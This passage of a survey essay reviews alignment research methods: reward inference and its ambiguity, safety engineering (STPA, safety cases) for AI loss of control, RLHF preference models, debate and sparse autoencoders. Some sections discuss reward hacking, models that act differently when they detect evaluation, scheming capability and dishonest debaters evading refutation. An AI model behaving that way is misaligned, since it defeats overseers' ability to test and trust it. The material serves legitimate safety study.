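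Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of data sources, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever actions have different effects in the old and new environments. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action, so a researcher who has good reason to exclude such rewards avoids this problem. Combining different kinds of data can also help, but most kinds leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues recommend adding data from other environments.

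### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which represents all of the agent's reasoning and biases and converts the reward into a policy.

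An agent that always runs the tests might want reliable programs and plan well. It might want unreliable ones and always choose the worst way of getting them. Or it might have no preference and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any policy when paired with a suitable planner. Someone who acted on the inferred reward could do at least half as badly as the worst possible choice.

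When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue its opposite leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot be used to determine whether the agent wants a thing or wants to avoid it. Explanations that ignore reasoning, such as one in which the agent follows a fixed rule, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases must be longer, but this argument is less secure, and they offer it as a conjecture.

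Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers need assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions. When a beginner at chess loses a queen, onlookers see a mistake rather than a wish to lose. Regularisation also depends on prior assumptions, but here a general preference for simplicity is not a strong enough prior.

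The theorem applies to observers who see only behaviour. A developer can also inspect a model's internal computations and knows how it was trained, and this evidence might rule out some planners. Inferring a goal from it would still require an assumption about which internal computations count as having a goal.

Researchers usually assume that agents are rational apart from random mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that this and the other standard assumptions are wrong in most applications. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a wrong assumption does. This requires a suitable measure of the distance between two reward functions. The ordinary numerical distance fails, because two functions with tiny values of opposite sign are close together but reward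 opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate's measure is zero only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In the coding example, suppose the two agents follow function F with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, and the observer measures their behaviour perfectly but believes the second factor is 0.92. The observer will calculate that a is 0.25 instead of −2, and will conclude that the agents' immediate reward favours running the tests when it actually favours skipping them.

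One can always get a unique answer by adding a convention, such as fixing the reward of a reference action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops such a method and states its conventions explicitly. It also warns that if the agent does not choose in the assumed way, the result is still well defined but is not necessarily the agent's own reward.

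### Applications to language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these ideas to language models. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the reward that RLHF has in effect trained into a model, in order to detect reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the developer did not intend. It compares the model's answers before and after this training. If training raised the probability of an answer to some prompt from p to q, the method gives the answer a reward of

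ln(q/p) + a constant for that prompt.

An answer whose probability rose from 10% to 40% would score 1.39 plus the constant, and one that fell from 10% to 5% would score −0.69 plus the same constant. Since probabilities of long answers are awkward to work with, the method trains a separate network to pick out one answer from the trained model among several from the original.

This version of the problem is easier than the coding example because it treats the whole answer as a single action, so there are no later rewards to account for. The formula leaves only a constant for each prompt unknown, and that constant does not affect which answer ranks higher. But the formula assumes that training found the ideal balance between raising the reward and staying close to the original model. The result is also best read as a summary of how training changed the model's answers, because a model could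 have learned those answers for several reasons. *IR$^3$* acknowledges that many rewards can produce the same policy.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier reward reconstructions for treating all pairs of better and worse answers alike. It concentrates on failures and describes the resulting rewards as sharper and more stable. This may well select a better reward among those that fit the data. But it would reduce the ambiguity only if the failures carried information that the other data lacked, because reweighting the same evidence cannot distinguish two rewards that predict it equally well.

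Other researchers have stopped looking for a single answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take after its environment changes, given every internal model of the world that is consistent with its behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies how to find a reward that preserves how players respond to one another, even if it differs from the true one, and shows that this can be impossible. For a safety decision, a reliable list of possible actions may be more useful than one confident guess about a model's goals.

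### Which tools alignment researchers have used

Alignment researchers have studied uniqueness in depth, unlike a neglected part of the discipline. Several of the main results come from people at AI safety organisations, but most of the proofs concern small, idealised decision problems.

Alignment researchers have paid less attention to stability, which *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) treats as the most important issue in its field. Skalse and Abate named only two earlier papers that analysed how robust inverse reinforcement learning is to wrong assumptions about behaviour in general. A stability estimate would be useful for reconstructions like *IR$^3$*. The formula suggests that the reconstructed reward is least certain for rare answers, which may include the harmful ones a developer most wants to find. Overestimating an answer's probability after training by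 one percentage point changes the reward by about 0.1 if the true probability is 10%, but by 2.4 if it is 0.1%.

Researchers already make some use of explicit priors. Noisy rationality is a prior of sorts, but researchers often adopt it for convenience, and few have tested how much their conclusions depend on it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points to psychologists' models of how people infer one another's goals as an alternative. The assumptions in these models are at least explicit enough for others to dispute. Reporting the inferred reward under several priors would show which conclusions hold when the assumptions change.

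Experiment design has the most unused potential. Amin and Singh's proof assumes that the experimenter can freely change the effects of actions, which is unrealistic when studying people but much less so when studying a language model in a simulated workplace. A developer can start the same model from the same point thousands of times, change one feature of the task, and concentrate on tasks where the candidate rewards predict different choices. In the coding example, the developer could vary how long the agent must wait for the reward at release.

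Such experiments assume that the model makes the same choices whether or not it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual identifiability results no longer apply when a model's behaviour depends on signs of evaluation and the evaluation is finite. A model that always wants to run the tests and one that wants to run them only when watched would act identically in every environment that looked like an experiment. Adding environments of that kind would not separate the two models, so the developer would need some that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use.

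## Hazard analysis and safety cases: methods taken from safety engineering

Even a model with exactly the goals its developer intended could contribute to an accident. Safety engineers study how harm arises in a whole system, including the people who use a machine, the rules they follow and the information they receive. AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods, hazard analysis and the safety case. Hazard analysis is the search for ways a system could cause harm, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

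### Harm without a failure

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The agent must renew a prescription if the patient's record contains no reason against it, and must otherwise send the request to a pharmacist. The laboratory must enter each day's test results by midnight. One morning, a blood test shows that a patient's kidneys can no longer clear a drug. The patient asks for more of it at 2 p.m., and the agent finds no reason against it in the record and renews the prescription. The laboratory enters the test result at 9 p.m.

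The agent and the laboratory have both met their specifications, so a reliability engineer would count no failure, yet the patient receives a dangerous drug. Thousands of tests without a failure could show that the agent's failure rate is low and still not reveal the problem, because the agent gives the right answer for every record it is given.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. An agent that crashes on half of all requests harms nobody as long as those requests go to the pharmacist and the pharmacist can keep up. Safety engineers therefore treat safety as a property of the whole system, separate from the reliability of its parts.

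### The four steps of STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find places where feedback and instructions fail to keep a system within safe limits. Many older hazard analysis techniques instead start with a part that breaks and trace the consequences.

Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible refuse to accept, such as serious injury to a patient. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard at the clinic is that a patient holds a valid prescription for a drug that a recent test has shown to be dangerous. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the clinic must not leave such a prescription in force.

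Next they draw the control structure, which shows who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. The agent issues renewals, and the pharmacist can suspend the agent. The agent gets information about patients from the record, and the pharmacist gets a daily report on the agent. Each controller relies on a process model, its picture of what it controls. The agent's picture of a patient may be a day old, and the pharmacist may wrongly believe that the agent sees new results at once.

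The third step takes each instruction and asks how it could be unsafe.

| The instruction is | Agent renews a prescription | Pharmacist suspends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A patient runs out of a drug they need | The agent repeats a known error |
| Given when it should not be | A test has shown the drug to be dangerous | Nobody is free to renew prescriptions by hand |
| Given at the wrong time | The latest result has not arrived | Dangerous prescriptions have already gone out |
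| Applied for the wrong duration | The renewal lasts six months, but the patient needs a check after one | The suspension ends before anyone has fixed the error |

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios explaining how each unsafe instruction could arise. The pharmacist might suspend the agent too late because the report comes only once a day, or because a manager has to approve the suspension. If the agent renews 40 prescriptions an hour and approval takes three hours, it will renew another 120 while the pharmacist waits. The analysts can then derive a requirement from each scenario. For example, the laboratory could mark a test as pending as soon as it takes the blood, and the agent could hold any renewal that depends on the result. That would prevent the original accident without retraining the model.

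### Two applications to loss of control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) examines a simple loop in which people operate a system that contains an AI model. It lists ways AI could make each part of the loop fail, including the people. For example, the model might pursue goals its designers did not intend, operators might be unwilling to shut down a system their organisation depends on, and governments might relax safeguards after an accident-free period that was only luck.

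Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent searches chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. The exercise shows that an analyst can use the list. But the same team wrote and applied it, and an imaginary agency has no accident record to check it against. They also left out systems with several AI agents and systems that modify their own training.

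In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analyzed a coding agent inside a typical frontier laboratory, which they reconstructed from public documents. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They combined STPA with two related methods, one for finding gaps in published plans and another for studying how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard.

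The published plans did not name who was responsible for four kinds of action, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting a deployment, although they did name someone who could expand one. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory may have such people without naming them publicly. The STPA analysis also showed that a stop command could come too late because a warning sits in a queue or the decision procedure is slow.

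The study of ordinary variation suggested that safeguards could weaken together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each choice may be reasonable, but staff make all of them under the same pressure to work faster. A model upgrade could suddenly have a similar effect if the monitors were still calibrated for the old model.

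Carlucci and colleagues discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They did not confirm that the remaining problems occur in practice, and they expect that other analysts would draw the control structure differently. They used a language model to generate many of the candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the selection.

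### Would a discussion have found the same hazards?

No one appears to have run a controlled comparison between STPA and unstructured expert discussion for AI. The closest attempt is *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applied STPA to a research agent inside an AI company and compared the results with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same situation. STPA identified factors such as security staff who lack the authority to stop a project when research leaders object. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison favoured STPA. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same factors.

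Mylius cites a more practical success at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and no second team tried a different method for comparison.

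Some indirect evidence comes from an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted any doubts. The reviewers then analysed it with a structured method other than STPA. Many of the eventual concerns were already in the pooled notes from the first reading. A few early doubts never received fuller treatment, including the objection that the case treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing. The reviewers had studied the structured method the week before, so it may have influenced their first reading.

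A fair test would give an STPA team and a discussion team the same system and the same number of hours. Suppose the STPA team finds 30 hazards and the discussion team finds 20, with 12 in common. The STPA team then found 60% of the discussion team's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 50 in total, including about 12 that neither team found. The true total is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one team to spot is likely to be hard for the other. Researchers would need several pairs of teams to separate the effect of the method from the skill of the analysts.

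### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases, and regulations required them from 1992. An operator has to explain why its own installation is safe enough, rather than just follow a list of rules.

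AI researchers published influential proposals for safety cases in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on them the same year. A typical safety case breaks one main claim into smaller ones and gives arguments and evidence for each. At the clinic, the main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to renew repeat prescriptions, and each smaller claim might be that the clinic has prevented a particular hazard. Mylius explains how STPA results could supply these smaller claims. The clinic could then see which parts of the argument to revise if the laboratory changed its deadline.

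In February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would put a model with certain dangerous capabilities on general release only if a corporate governance body approved its safety case. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The 2026 version instead recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that such risks are contained, but adds that Anthropic cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. The company does promise to meet it if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Otherwise, its main commitment is to publish Risk Reports, which explain how it assessed its models' risks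 and whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

| | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety case | Risk Report |
| When it is due | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Every three to six months |
| Decision it informs | External release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, high-risk internal use | Whether to continue development and deployment |
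| Who decides | An internal governance function | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside review | Where required or appropriate | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

A critical capability level is one at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind does not require a safety case to continue developing a model that reaches such a level. Anthropic does not issue a report with every release, but a significantly more capable public model needs its own published analysis.

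### The Nimrod and paper safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paper exercise. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. An independent adviser endorsed the work without checking it properly.

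Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that argue a system is safe without making it safer, and Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could fall into this. They found that AI safety cases mostly argue about a finished model. In aviation, the safety argument begins with the design and continues until the aircraft is retired, and successful tests are only one part of it. A developer that considers safety only at the end can still test the model and restrict its use, but changing the training data would require expensive retraining. The developer also has a strong commercial reason to accept whatever argument supports release.

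AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this record no longer supports safety cases if AI researchers adopt the name without the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues credit the AI work with rigorous testing and want to repair the approach rather than abandon it.

### Written doubts and outside reviewers

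Supporters of safety cases reply that a developer should list the reasons its argument might be wrong, which they call defeaters, and let outsiders look for more. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists several defeaters in a worked example. One is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that two supporting claims rest on the same evaluation method, so a single flaw could undermine both. The paper leaves both unresolved but warns against taking this as a sign that the case will fail.

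Navaie's pilot sample had no outside checks, and the review of Google DeepMind's case shows what they can add. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. To support the stealth requirement, it claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

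The reviewers responded by citing the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, not sabotage. The CrowdStrike outage still contradicts the claim as written, because a single change caused enormous damage without anyone hiding anything.

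The reviewers also judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was less stealthy than top humans on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that this would hold in use. Measurement theorists are concerned with this gap between a test score and the construct it is meant to measure.

The Nimrod's safety case also had open hazards and an independent adviser, so written doubts and outside reviewers are not enough by themselves. Reviewers need time, access and someone who has to act on what they find. The Google DeepMind review took about four person-months and involved little contact with the company. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, so a review on that scale would need about four people working full-time. Anthropic sends reviewers the report around the time its board receives it, after the chief executive approves it. The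 review can therefore influence later decisions more easily than the decision it examines, though Anthropic hopes to schedule the review earlier and lets reviewers publish their disagreements.

### Decisions or vocabulary

Google DeepMind has added safety cases to its written procedure. A model that reaches a critical capability level needs an accepted safety case before general release, but the governance function that accepts it is internal. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

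No one appears to have published an example of a safety case preventing, delaying or restricting an AI model's release. The outside reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 safety case could not tell whether it had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a piece of research. That release is also a weak test of whether a safety case can stop a deployment, because Google DeepMind had reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for any critical capability.

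STPA has had even less visible influence on developers. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way to identify hazards. The research also depends on a small group. Sean Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control studies and the outside review, and Stephen Barrett and James Walpole each worked on two of the three.

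Safety engineering methods appear to have changed vocabulary and some release procedures, but there is no good evidence yet that they have changed decisions. Developers could provide such evidence by publishing, with each safety case, the hazards they found and what they did about them. A redesigned safeguard or a narrower release would be stronger evidence than another approved document.

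## Three methods that alignment research took from other fields

Alignment researchers have adopted three other methods more fully than safety cases: paired comparison from psychology, interactive proofs from complexity theory, and sparse coding from neuroscience. A borrowed method counts as successful here if it changed what researchers build or test, and all three did. But a method can change a field's work even if researchers don't also adopt the checks its original users relied on.

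### Paired comparison: from crimes to chatbot answers

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure attributes that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think a crime is. Most people struggle to give a crime a number but can easily say which of two is worse. Thurstone assumed that each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. People disagree about the order of two items more often when their averages are close together, so the share of people who choose one item over the other indicates how far apart the averages are.

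The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler version in 1952. It is the formula that reward models use, with r_A and r_B here as the positions of two items on the scale:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

For a gap of 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the probability is 1/1.33, or about 75%. The odds are three to one.

Putting every item on a single scale is a strong assumption. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Each result implies a gap of 1.1 on the scale, so A and C should be 2.2 apart, and people should choose A over C 90% of the time. If they chose A only 60% of the time, no set of positions could explain all three results.

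Majority preferences can even run in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if the raters were indifferent.

Psychologists and statisticians knew about this problem and developed tests for it, including one that Frederick Mosteller published in 1951. A common type of test takes the difference between each observed count and the count that the scale predicts, squares it, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the results. If 12 people judge each pair in the circular example and split 8 to 4 every time, the total is 4.0, just above 3.84, the usual threshold for rejecting the single scale with three items. So 36 judgements could be enough to detect the circle.

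Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues brought the method to modern AI training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared short clips of simulated robots and video games, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Thurstone had estimated one position for each crime, but the reward model calculates a score from a clip's content, so it can score clips that nobody has compared. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

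The purpose also changed, since Thurstone's scale was the end product, while a reward model sets a target for further training. A slightly misplaced item does little harm in a table of crimes, but RLHF steers the model towards whichever answers score highest, including those whose scores are too high.

Alignment research mostly did not adopt the older tests of whether judgements fit a single scale, partly because its data do not allow them. The tests need several people to judge the same pairs, but preference data for language models often contain only two answers to each prompt and one judgement. A single judgement between two answers always fits a single scale, so such data can't contradict the scale for that prompt. If one rater ranks several answers at once, the ranking format rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

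Developers usually check how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that a person chose. This is useful but does not test the formula, because doubling every score would leave that accuracy unchanged while turning a predicted 75% into 90%. A better check would be to collect pairs whose scores differ by about 1.1 and see whether people choose the higher-scoring answer about 75% of the time. Even that would not show whether every rater leans towards A or three quarters of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models trained on unstable labels looked normal on standard measures, which suggests that the missing checks matter.

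Paired comparison is still the most successful of the three methods, because it changed how developers train the models that people use. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method from 2023, relies on the same formula to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Interactive proofs: from verifiers to human judges

Complexity theorists study how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. In the 1980s they began to ask what a weak verifier could learn from a much more powerful prover that might lie.

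Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see two colours always answers correctly, but one who is lying has to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore give the verifier good evidence that the colours differ, even though the verifier never sees them.

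Around 1990, theorists proved that a verifier using questions of this general kind can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) brought this line of work to alignment by replacing the prover with two competing models and the verifier with a human judge. For example, suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has no time to add them up. The judge asks the dishonest model for the totals of the two halves. If its overall total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be wrong too. The honest model points to a wrong half, and the judge asks for it to be split again. After ten splits, the models are arguing about a single receipt. The judge has checked ten small additions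 and one receipt instead of doing 1,023 additions.

Taking turns also helps with questions that have no short proof. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win within 20 moves of a board game. With 30 options at each move, the game has more than 10^29 possible sequences of moves. In a debate, each model plays one side, and the judge watches a single game. If the first player can force a win, a model that plays that side perfectly will win.

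Irving and colleagues used this reasoning to show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. The same judge reading a single argument could settle only problems whose answers have short proofs.

### Later theory and experiments

In the original version of debate, perfect play might require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a task of size 50, that could mean 125,000 steps (50^3) instead of about a quadrillion (2^50). The protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random.

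Another difficulty is that an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. If a dishonest model offers 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, an honest model that can only challenge a step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The receipts example avoids this problem because the honest model can add up either half of the receipts.

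*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a protocol in which honesty takes about as much computing power as dishonesty. Its guarantee assumes stability, which means roughly that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the intermediate claims.

Complexity theory also assumes a verifier that follows its procedure without mistakes, but human judges make mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines this weakness by separating what a debater argues from how it argues. Its instructions to the debating model fix the evidence, the conclusion and the degree of certainty, while a separate plan controls the style. If judges change their verdicts when only the style changes, the formal guarantee does not apply to them.

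The experimental evidence is encouraging but narrower than the theory. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate only in a simple game about images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. They presented debate in ordinary language only as a proposal.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters who had read a long text and human judges who had not. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate.

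These judges lacked information rather than ability, and could have answered most of the questions by reading the text. Reading a text wouldn't be enough for someone supervising a model that reasons better than they do. The later experiments on scientific discoveries came closer to that situation, and in them debate helped human judges more reliably than it helped weaker AI judges. Developers would probably want AI judges for most of the work, since people cannot watch millions of debates.

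### The older research on argument

A forum post about gaps in alignment research criticised the 2018 debate proposal for not mentioning some two decades of work on formal argument dialogues. Researchers in that field specify which moves a participant may make (such as asserting, challenging or conceding a claim), who may move next, and how the exchange determines the winner. Others have since used these frameworks to formalise AI debate, which shows that the two problems share enough structure for the comparison to be fair.

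It is less clear what the older work would have changed. A typical theory of argument starts with a set of arguments and a record of which ones defeat which. If argument B defeats A, and C defeats B, then A stands again as long as nothing defeats C. A judge who already knows that C defeats B can use the theory to decide what to accept. Complexity theory addresses an earlier problem, which is that the judge may not be able to tell whether C defeats B. So the dialogue literature could not have supplied the PSPACE result.

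Earlier work on formal dialogues might have helped with the rules of debate. The dispute over receipts works only if a debater can't change an earlier total when an opponent finds the mistake. Formal dialogues handle this by keeping a list of the claims each participant is committed to. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters avoided refutation by exploiting ambiguous wording, and they added cross-examination to hold debaters to one meaning. Someone who knew the older work might have anticipated the problem, though its rules would still have needed adapting to ordinary language, where it's often unclear whether two sentences make the same claim.

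Debate has changed what alignment researchers study much more than what companies build. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explores how the method could support an argument that a model is safe. Theoretical work continues in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the latter a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, says that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate. But there is no documented case of a leading company using debate in production.

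### Sparse coding: from vision to language models

Some cells in the part of the brain that first processes vision respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such cells could result from an efficient way of describing natural scenes. They treated each image as a sum of basic patterns, where pattern φ_i has strength a_i, and searched for patterns and strengths that minimise

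(image − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ |a_i|.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the image. The second penalises activity, weighted by the constant λ. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including the absolute value shown here, and all gave similar results. The penalty favours descriptions that use few patterns. For example, strengths of 3 and 4 have the same overall size as strengths of 5 and 0, by Pythagoras's theorem, but the penalty is 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second.

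They trained the system on small patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the 192 patterns looked like short edges or stripes, much like those that the brain cells detect. They also tested the method on artificial images made from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. This check was important because nobody knows the true components of a natural image.

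In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used the same idea to interpret a small language model. One neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If only a few features are active at once, sparse coding might separate them. Trenton Bricken knew both neuroscience and AI, and his Harvard thesis was titled *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025).

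Bricken and colleagues replaced the image with the activity of 512 neurons and looked for between 512 and 131,072 features. Olshausen and Field's algorithm had adjusted the strengths for each image until they settled. Bricken and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a simple formula that calculates all the strengths in one step, then reconstructs the neurons' activity from them.

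The team had tried several classic methods but chose an autoencoder, partly because it could handle their eight billion training examples more easily. They also worried that the stronger methods might find features that the language model itself could not use. In May 2024, Anthropic (2024) extended the method from this one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool for interpretability researchers.

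### When an autoencoder can find the true features

The simpler method lacked the guarantees that mathematicians had proved for classical sparse coding. To see why a guarantee is needed, suppose two numbers describe a model's activity. A feature for French text adds 1 to the first number, and a feature for legal text adds 1 to the second. A possible third feature, for French law, adds 0.71 to both.

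If the activity is (1, 1), either the first two features are each active with strength 1, or the third, French law, is active with strength 1.41. Both explanations reconstruct the activity almost perfectly. The penalty is 2 for the two-feature explanation and 1.41 for the one-feature explanation, so the method will select French law whether or not the model has such a feature. This ambiguity would disappear if only one feature could be active at a time.

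*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives three conditions for recovering the true features from data. Every example must be an exact sum of at most k features, no two different sums of this size may give the same result, and there must be enough varied examples. Under these conditions, any method that reconstructs the data with at most k features per example will find the true ones, apart from their order and scale.

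With ten possible features and two active at a time, there are 45 pairs, and three random examples of each pair are enough, or 135 in total. With 3,200 features and 20 active at a time, the same formula gives about 10^53 examples, though far fewer are enough in some cases. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that the number of examples needed can grow only slightly faster than the number of features. But that result assumes as many features as dimensions, and researchers use autoencoders because they expect many more features than dimensions.

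Newer results cover sparse autoencoders themselves. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they can recover the true features when two features are almost never active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a training method and proves that it recovers the true features if the data follow a particular statistical model. Neither paper shows that a real language model meets its conditions.

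*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies the weaker requirement that two training runs on the same data should give nearly the same answer. Ordinary autoencoders often fail to meet it. The paper proves that even two autoencoders with identical features can activate different ones on the same example.

Their remedy comes from the older field. If z lists the strengths and D converts them into neuron activity, the restricted isometry property requires that

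(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the length of z and δ is a small number. Suppose two sparse descriptions gave the same activity. Their difference would also be fairly sparse, and D would turn it into zero. But the rule says that D can't shrink a sparse list to zero unless the list was zero already, so the two descriptions must be the same.

Checking every combination of features would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data. They also let features have negative strengths, because ordinary autoencoders waste capacity on pairs of opposite features. The new versions were more stable than a standard design and reconstructed the activity better. Stability does not prove that the model uses these features, since two runs could produce the same wrong ones, but features that change between runs are unlikely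 to all be right.

### Doubts about the features

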